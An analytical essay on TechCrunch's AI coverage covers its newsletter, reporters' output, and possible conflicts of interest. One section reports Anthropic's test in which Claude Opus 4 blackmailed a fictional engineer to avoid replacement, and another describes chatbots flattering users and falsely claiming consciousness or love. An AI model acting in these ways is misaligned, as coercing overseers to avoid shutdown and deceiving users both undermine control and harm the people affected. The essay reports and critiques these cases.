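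Zeff reported the accusations accurately but interviewed mostly people from the groups under attack, and the headline reflected their point of view. He ended by suggesting that Silicon Valley's resistance might be a sign that the safety groups were succeeding. That inference is weak, because companies also fight critics they consider merely wrong or irritating. Sacks's charge doesn't fit SB 53 well either, because the bill's main duties fell on the biggest developers, including Anthropic, and not on small startups.

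### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail story

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of more than a hundred pages. Zeff's story that day, *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*, covered a test that takes up less than a page of the card.

Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it access to invented emails. It also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails said that the new system was more capable but shared the model's values, and more often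 when they implied that the new system had different values.

The headline did not mention that the engineer and the company were fictional. "When engineers try to take it offline" sounds like something that had happened to Anthropic's staff, perhaps repeatedly. The headline also left out that Anthropic had deliberately limited the model to two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and had found that it strongly preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers by email, when these were available.

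Zeff's text supplied most of this. He described the fictional company and the emails, gave the 84% figure with its condition, and explained that Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail a last resort. But the figure is easy to misread even in context, because it is the rate within a scenario built to produce blackmail. Anthropic concluded that, in the finished model generally, such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit". Both can be true, since a model may blackmail often in that scenario and rarely elsewhere.

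One sentence in the article was more misleading than the headline. Zeff wrote that concerning behaviour in the Claude 4 models had led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, then described the new protections, followed by the blackmail. Anthropic had in fact introduced those protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

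Other outlets had much the same trouble with headlines. Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) mentioned the fictional test only in the summary under the headline. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was a little more careful, because an "ability" is closer to what a laboratory test can establish. At TechCrunch, Wiggers wrote a better headline on the same day for a story from the same document, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 AI model*. The words "early version" were important because the outside testers, Apollo Research, had examined a version that was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault that Anthropic says it largely fixed before release.

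Some readers of Zeff's story thought that Anthropic had staged the scenario to make its product look more advanced than it was. In one online discussion, another reader replied by blaming TechCrunch's presentation, saying that Anthropic had been publishing such tests for some time and had described the set-up openly. The publicity theory also fits badly with Anthropic's June 2025 study, *Agentic misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers and found that rival companies' models also resorted to blackmail. Zeff covered that study too, under a headline that made clear the problem was not limited to Claude.

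Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Anthropic had taught Claude 4 to behave well almost entirely through ordinary chat, with hardly any examples of the model using tools and acting on its own. They think the model treated the prompt in the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI systems tend to do in fiction. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher, had told Wiggers something similar a month before the blackmail story. According to MIT News, Casper described models as imitators without stable beliefs or preferences.

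Training on similar scenarios cut the blackmail rate to nearly zero in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successors. Training on examples in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked better, apparently because they taught it reasons and not just the right answer to one test. The sceptical readers were right that the scenario was contrived, but it had exposed a real fault.

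### Chatbots that pass for people

In "Against pseudanthropy", which TechCrunch published in December 2023, Coldewey proposed banning software from "pseudanthropy", his word for impersonating humans. He argued that without a ban, billions of people would deal with machines without knowing it, and might act differently if they knew. He said people should be able to immediately recognise anything an AI system produced, without an expert or special software.

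Coldewey proposed six rules. AI-generated text would have to rhyme. AI systems could not present a face or personal identity, or claim to feel or think. Figures, decisions and answers from AI would carry a special mark, and AI images would have a clipped corner. The remaining rule, which has less to do with impersonation, would bar AI from making life-or-death decisions. The rhyming rule attracted the most teasing. jmason.ie's *Against pseudanthropy* (2023), a blog post that otherwise praised the essay, found it a bit silly. The rule does meet Coldewey's own standard, since people can notice rhyme without a detector.

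The rules may seem silly, but a more serious objection is that they would restrain only people who obeyed them. Anyone can run an open model on their own computer, or use a second program to turn verse back into prose. If most machine text rhymed, readers would have more reason to trust text that didn't, which would help a fraudster with an unmarked model. A defender could answer that most people use AI through products from large companies, which generally follow the law, and that few of those products are frauds. This answer supports labelling commercial chatbots, but people still wouldn't be able to recognise all AI output on sight.

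Researchers have since made milder versions of the same case. In a passage that FlowingData reprinted, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wanted ChatGPT to stop apologising in the first person. He suggested it instead state that OpenAI had designed it not to answer a certain kind of request, which would make clear who was responsible.

Bellan's interest in how people use AI soon led her to the same problem. *AI sycophancy isn't just a quirk, experts consider it a 'dark pattern' to turn users into profit* (August 25, 2025) describes a woman whose custom Meta chatbot claimed within days to be conscious and in love with her. Experts told Bellan that flattery and constant use of "I" and "you" encouraged people to think of the software as a person. Meta replied that it labels its AI characters clearly and that this was an abnormal case. Bellan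 had the woman's transcripts, which are good evidence of what one chatbot did but don't show how often chatbots behave this way.

In *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* (October 13, 2025), Bellan reported that Newsom had signed SB 243. The law requires companion chatbots to make clear that they are artificial and to remind children to take breaks. It also forbids the chatbots from posing as health professionals and requires their operators to have procedures for users who talk about suicide.

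## The newsletter, the volume of output and the desk's standing with readers

The AI desk summarized its week's coverage in an email newsletter, *This Week in AI*, for a little over eight months in 2024 and 2025. The newsletter grew out of a column about scientific papers that Coldewey was writing two years before ChatGPT came out.

### From research column to newsletter

Coldewey's column was called Deep Science. An edition from September 2020, TechCrunch's *Dog detectors, Mars mappers and AI-scrambling sweaters*, began by saying that researchers published far too many papers for anyone to read, especially in machine learning, and promised to pick out and explain the important ones. It first covered the confirmation of 50 planets outside the solar system, then moved to Earth and the human body.

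By September 2022, TechCrunch was running a column with a nearly identical introduction called Perceptron, named after an early type of neural network. *Perceptron* (2022) covered PaLI, a Google system that could perform tasks in over 100 languages, and Source+, a Berlin group's project to let artists choose whether AI developers could use their work. Another edition described a Meta system for compressing audio and MIT research on using sound to help machines picture their surroundings.

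*This Week in AI* began as another semi-regular column. On June 5, 2024, TechCrunch turned it into an email newsletter, the site's first about AI. TechCrunch's *This Week in AI* (2024) led that day with former OpenAI employees who wanted the company to be more open about safety and to protect whistleblowers. It also reported that OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, a fusion startup partly owned by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recused himself from the talks.

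Deep Science and Perceptron were about research, whereas the newsletter was mostly about companies and had only one or two research items an issue. Readers got more news about companies such as OpenAI and less about research such as the Mars mapping work.

The last issue before a break came out on February 19, 2025, according to a dated summary of *This Week in AI* (2025). If the newsletter appeared every Wednesday, there were at most 38 issues. Wiggers told readers it was "going on hiatus for a bit" and directed them to TechCrunch's daily newsletters. He gave no reason, but he became AI editor three weeks later and may have needed the time. He set no return date, and it is unclear whether the newsletter came back.

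Other outlets kept publishing their AI newsletters. In December 2025, The Information's *Newsletters* page offered subscribers an AI newsletter by Stephanie Palazzolo four times a week, and by July 2026 TIME's *In the Loop* came out twice a week. TechCrunch gave up a direct way to reach the readers most interested in AI when it stopped its own newsletter, even for a while.

The February issue of TechCrunch's *This Week in AI* shows how Wiggers put the newsletter together. It opened with a short essay, followed by five news items, a research paper of the week, a model of the week and a "grab bag". At least two of the news items pointed to colleagues' work: Zeff's on OpenAI's attempt to make ChatGPT less restrictive and Sawers's on a European project to build open language models. The research paper was OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a test of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs, on which the best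 model scored 40.3%. Wiggers added the useful caveat that the researchers had left out newer models, including OpenAI's own o3-mini.

The essay was weaker. Elon Musk's company xAI had just released Grok 3, which beat several leading models on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Wiggers objected that companies usually report their own scores and that popular benchmarks test obscure knowledge of little use to most people. He quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who wanted better tests and independent bodies to run them. But Wiggers ended by half-endorsing a suggestion from Roon, a pseudonymous poster on X, to pay less attention to new models and benchmarks unless there was a major technical breakthrough. He didn't mention that Roon was widely known to work at OpenAI, one of the companies whose models Grok 3 had beaten.

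Mollick's proposal was better, and Wiggers's later work supports it. Within two months, Wiggers had published the stories on Llama 4 and o3, which both depended on close attention to benchmarks.

In 2024, TechCrunch also ran *Women in AI*, a series of interviews with women working in AI research, policy and business. It featured people who rarely appeared in stories about funding rounds and model launches. As profiles, the interviews were better suited to introducing someone's work than to examining it critically.

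### The issue on Chevron deference

The newsletter also let Wiggers argue a case, which he could not do in a launch story. In the July 3, 2024 issue, *With Chevron's demise, AI regulation seems dead in the water*, he discussed a Supreme Court ruling from the previous Friday.

Congress often writes laws in general terms and leaves a federal agency to work out the details. Under "Chevron deference", named after a 1984 case, a court had to accept the agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule, so judges must now decide for themselves what the law means.

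Suppose Congress required companies to test "high-risk" AI systems but did not define the term. Under the old rule, an agency could decide which systems were high-risk and revise the list as the technology changed, and a judge had to accept its decision even if he or she would have decided differently. After the ruling, a company could ask the judge to decide instead. Wiggers argued that Congress would therefore have to write very specific laws that would survive in court, and that it would struggle to do so for a technology that changes so quickly and unpredictably.

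This is a reasonable worry. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 three months later raised a related problem. A legislature that has to set measures of how dangerous a model is in advance is likely to get some of them wrong.

But the headline goes too far. "Federal AI regulation just got harder" would have been more accurate. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and a court then mainly checks that the agency has stayed within the limits Congress set. The ruling also didn't affect how state regulators read state laws. California's legislature was considering SB 1047 at the time, and SB 53 became law the following year.

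Others who wrote about the ruling that summer were more measured. Kendrick (2024), in *SCOTUS muddies the AI regulation waters with Chevron decision*, wrote that federal rules, including those on AI, could now face more legal challenges, but did not declare them dead. Murdick and Daniels (2024), in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts*, agreed that AI had become more complicated to regulate but said there was another way to do it. Murdick and Daniels both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

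Axios' *AI+* (2024) led with the ruling a day before TechCrunch covered it, and presented it as a setback for efforts to limit the power of the largest technology companies. Wiggers added the question of what the ruling meant for AI laws that Congress had not yet written.

The rest of the issue briefly covered the week's news. In an environmental report, Google had avoided saying how much energy its AI used. The design company Figma had withdrawn an AI feature after users accused it of copying Apple's weather app, and Meta had softened its "Made with AI" label because it kept appearing on real photographs. New York State was giving robot animals to lonely older people. Another item covered research at Northeastern University into how language models handle tokens. Wiggers published his explainer on tokens three days later, so the newsletter was probably also a place to try out subjects for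 longer articles.

### How much the reporters wrote

Wiggers's TechCrunch author page listed his stories newest first, so the entries between two consecutive newsletters show what he wrote in a week. As of about July 9, 2024, the page had 12 entries between the Chevron issue and the one before it. Two were standing guides to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which presumably moved up the list when he updated them. The other ten were new stories, all related to AI, which makes 11 with the newsletter.

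At that rate, a reporter working 48 weeks a year would produce about 530 pieces. Lunden averaged 500 stories a year (6,500 in 13 years), and Dillet about 270 (3,500 over a similar period). Wiggers was therefore writing about as much as Lunden, one of the most prolific reporters TechCrunch ever had, and almost twice as much as Dillet, another veteran.

One week is a small sample, but it doesn't seem to have been unusual. The whole page has 30 entries and appears to cover about two weeks, so the overall rate is, if anything, slightly higher. Some of the stories had little to do with AI, such as one on a startup that helps software companies handle payments. That is unsurprising, since the reporter's title was still senior enterprise reporter.

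Zeff was writing less, and less of his work was about AI. TechCrunch's page for Zeff, saved on July 13, 2024, shows four stories, apparently all from that week. One was about a tool from Anthropic that helps developers write better instructions for its models. The others covered Donald Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts, a man charged with slashing the tyres of 17 robotaxis, and a lawsuit over severance pay at Twitter. The page described him as a specialist in AI and emerging technologies. He had joined that year, and four stories are little evidence of what he wrote later, but they show that a reporter's job title doesn't reliably indicate how much they write about AI.

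Eleven pieces in a 40-hour week average less than four hours each. That's enough time to read an announcement, speak to one or two people and write a few hundred words. Several of Wiggers's stories that week were of this kind, including pieces on the chip designer Axelera and on Orby AI, which automates office work. A reporter can't properly test a product, read a long court record or win the trust of a frightened employee in four hours.

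The pace varied around that average. Wiggers also covered two studies of how well Gemini made sense of very large amounts of data, and the evidence on using chatbots as therapists. Both stories would have taken longer than a funding announcement. The fast pace also had a benefit, because a reporter who writes about every model release remembers what companies said last time, and the o3 story depended on that kind of memory. Bellan's article on the chatbot that professed love for its user instead required time to read one person's transcripts and consult experts about them. A desk with only a few people has to choose between these two kinds of work most weeks.

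Counting the desk's own stories also understates how much TechCrunch publishes on AI. A December 2025 copy of its topic page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists 30 stories from the preceding year, 18 of them by the climate reporter Tim De Chant. Many of these were about data centres' electricity use. The list omits most of the AI desk's own articles, so it can't be used to calculate a total, but it shows that AI coverage had spread well beyond the desk. The counts for Wiggers and Zeff predate Brandom and Bellan's time on the beat, so they don't show the desk's pace in 2026.

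### What outsiders think of it

There is little independent evidence about the AI desk's reputation. Most of it concerns TechCrunch as a whole, and the best numbers are old.

Techmeme, a site that selects and ranks the day's technology headlines, once rated TechCrunch highly. In May 2015, Poynter (2015), a journalism institute, reprinted Techmeme's list of the ten writers whom other technology articles linked to most. Four worked for TechCrunch, including Lunden in second place. Techmeme's *Authors, ranked by Leadership* (2015) still had four TechCrunch writers in the top eight that November, and TechCrunch ranked first among publications.

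The method favored prolific sites. Gabe Rivera, who runs Techmeme, later added a note to *Techmeme adds an author leaderboard* (Rivera, 2015) explaining that a post had received too large a boost merely for appearing on the site, even if few people linked to it. In 2017 he changed the formula to give more credit to scoops and other widely cited work. The 2015 rankings came seven years before Wiggers arrived, so they can't be evidence about the AI desk.

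Rivera's recent comments are less encouraging for TechCrunch. In *Explaining, at some length, Techmeme's 20 years of consistency* (2025), he defended technology journalism against the claim that it is dying. He cited Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times, the New York Times and three newsletters as financially healthy and influential. He did not mention TechCrunch. He acknowledged that publications that chased traffic and relied on advertising had declined, and said that the publications known for scoops had changed over the years.

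This is limited evidence about TechCrunch, because Rivera was giving examples and named no publication in decline, and TechCrunch has income from events as well as advertising. Still, most of the outlets he praised charge their readers, unlike TechCrunch. Techmeme also vets every link that people submit, and Rivera wrote that it is more selective about new headlines than about links added beneath existing ones. A reporter who writes two stories a day probably can't expect most of them to appear there.

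In their guidance on frequently cited sources, Wikipedia's editors advise care over whether a TechCrunch article comes from its staff, whether the writer has a conflict of interest and how far the piece relies on publicity material. They accept that TechCrunch can be useful for confirming a fact but treat it as weaker evidence that a company is important enough to deserve a Wikipedia article. That seems about right for a site that has written up thousands of startups soon after they raised money. The guidance covers the whole publication, though, and applies better to a short funding story than to Wiggers's work on benchmarks.

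Evidence about the AI reporters is more favourable but thin. Wired hired Zeff for nearly the same beat, The Verge credited TechCrunch on Llama 4, and Ball recommended its summary of SB 1047 even though he had strong views on the bill. People with inside knowledge also talked to the desk. In October 2025, Zeff posted a comment he had obtained from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who was worried by how the company had handled a user's long delusional exchange with ChatGPT. The New York Times had already covered the user's case, so Zeff's story was valuable for Adler's analysis. These examples are not a survey of opinion, and people who thought poorly of the coverage had little reason to write about it.

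TechCrunch still seems to attract readers from the industry. Similarweb (2026), which estimates web traffic, listed The Verge and TechCrunch first among Techmeme's competitors in April 2026. The list is based on similarity between sites and doesn't show how many people visit TechCrunch or read its AI stories.

### The companies on the stage

TechCrunch's events are the most obvious reason to doubt its independence. The AI companies and investors it reports on are also the speakers, sponsors and paying guests its conferences need. TechCrunch advertised more than 200 sessions on six stages for Disrupt in October 2026, with over 250 speakers from the industry. It needs to stay on good terms with people in the industry to fill a programme of that size.

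The same copy of the AI page carries commercial material close to the journalism. The menu lists partner articles and the services of TechCrunch Brand Studio, which produces material for advertisers. Further down, an advertisement promotes a StrictlyVC evening in Palo Alto with well-known founders and investors and good networking. Loizos, TechCrunch's editor in chief, founded StrictlyVC.

One story on the page is some evidence against the suspicion that appearing at the Disrupt conference protects a company from bad publicity. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported an accusation that the AI search company Perplexity had been collecting material from websites that had explicitly blocked it. The photograph with the article showed Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, speaking at Disrupt the year before.

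That is reassuring about stories that come from outside, which competitors would publish anyway. It is less reassuring about stories that only TechCrunch would have found, because a reporter might drop or soften them without anyone noticing. A reporter who interviews a chief executive on stage in October may need a frank answer from the same person in November. The senior AI reporter job that TechCrunch advertised in 2025 came with this difficulty.

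Labels on partner articles help readers tell advertising from reporting, but they don't address the conflict of interest created by conferences. Disclosing in relevant stories that a company had sponsored an event or sent a speaker would tell readers more and take little effort. A researcher could also compare TechCrunch's coverage of Disrupt sponsors with its coverage of their rivals. Without such a comparison, the conflict of interest is a good reason to read friendly coverage of a sponsor with care, but it isn't evidence that TechCrunch has changed a story to please one.
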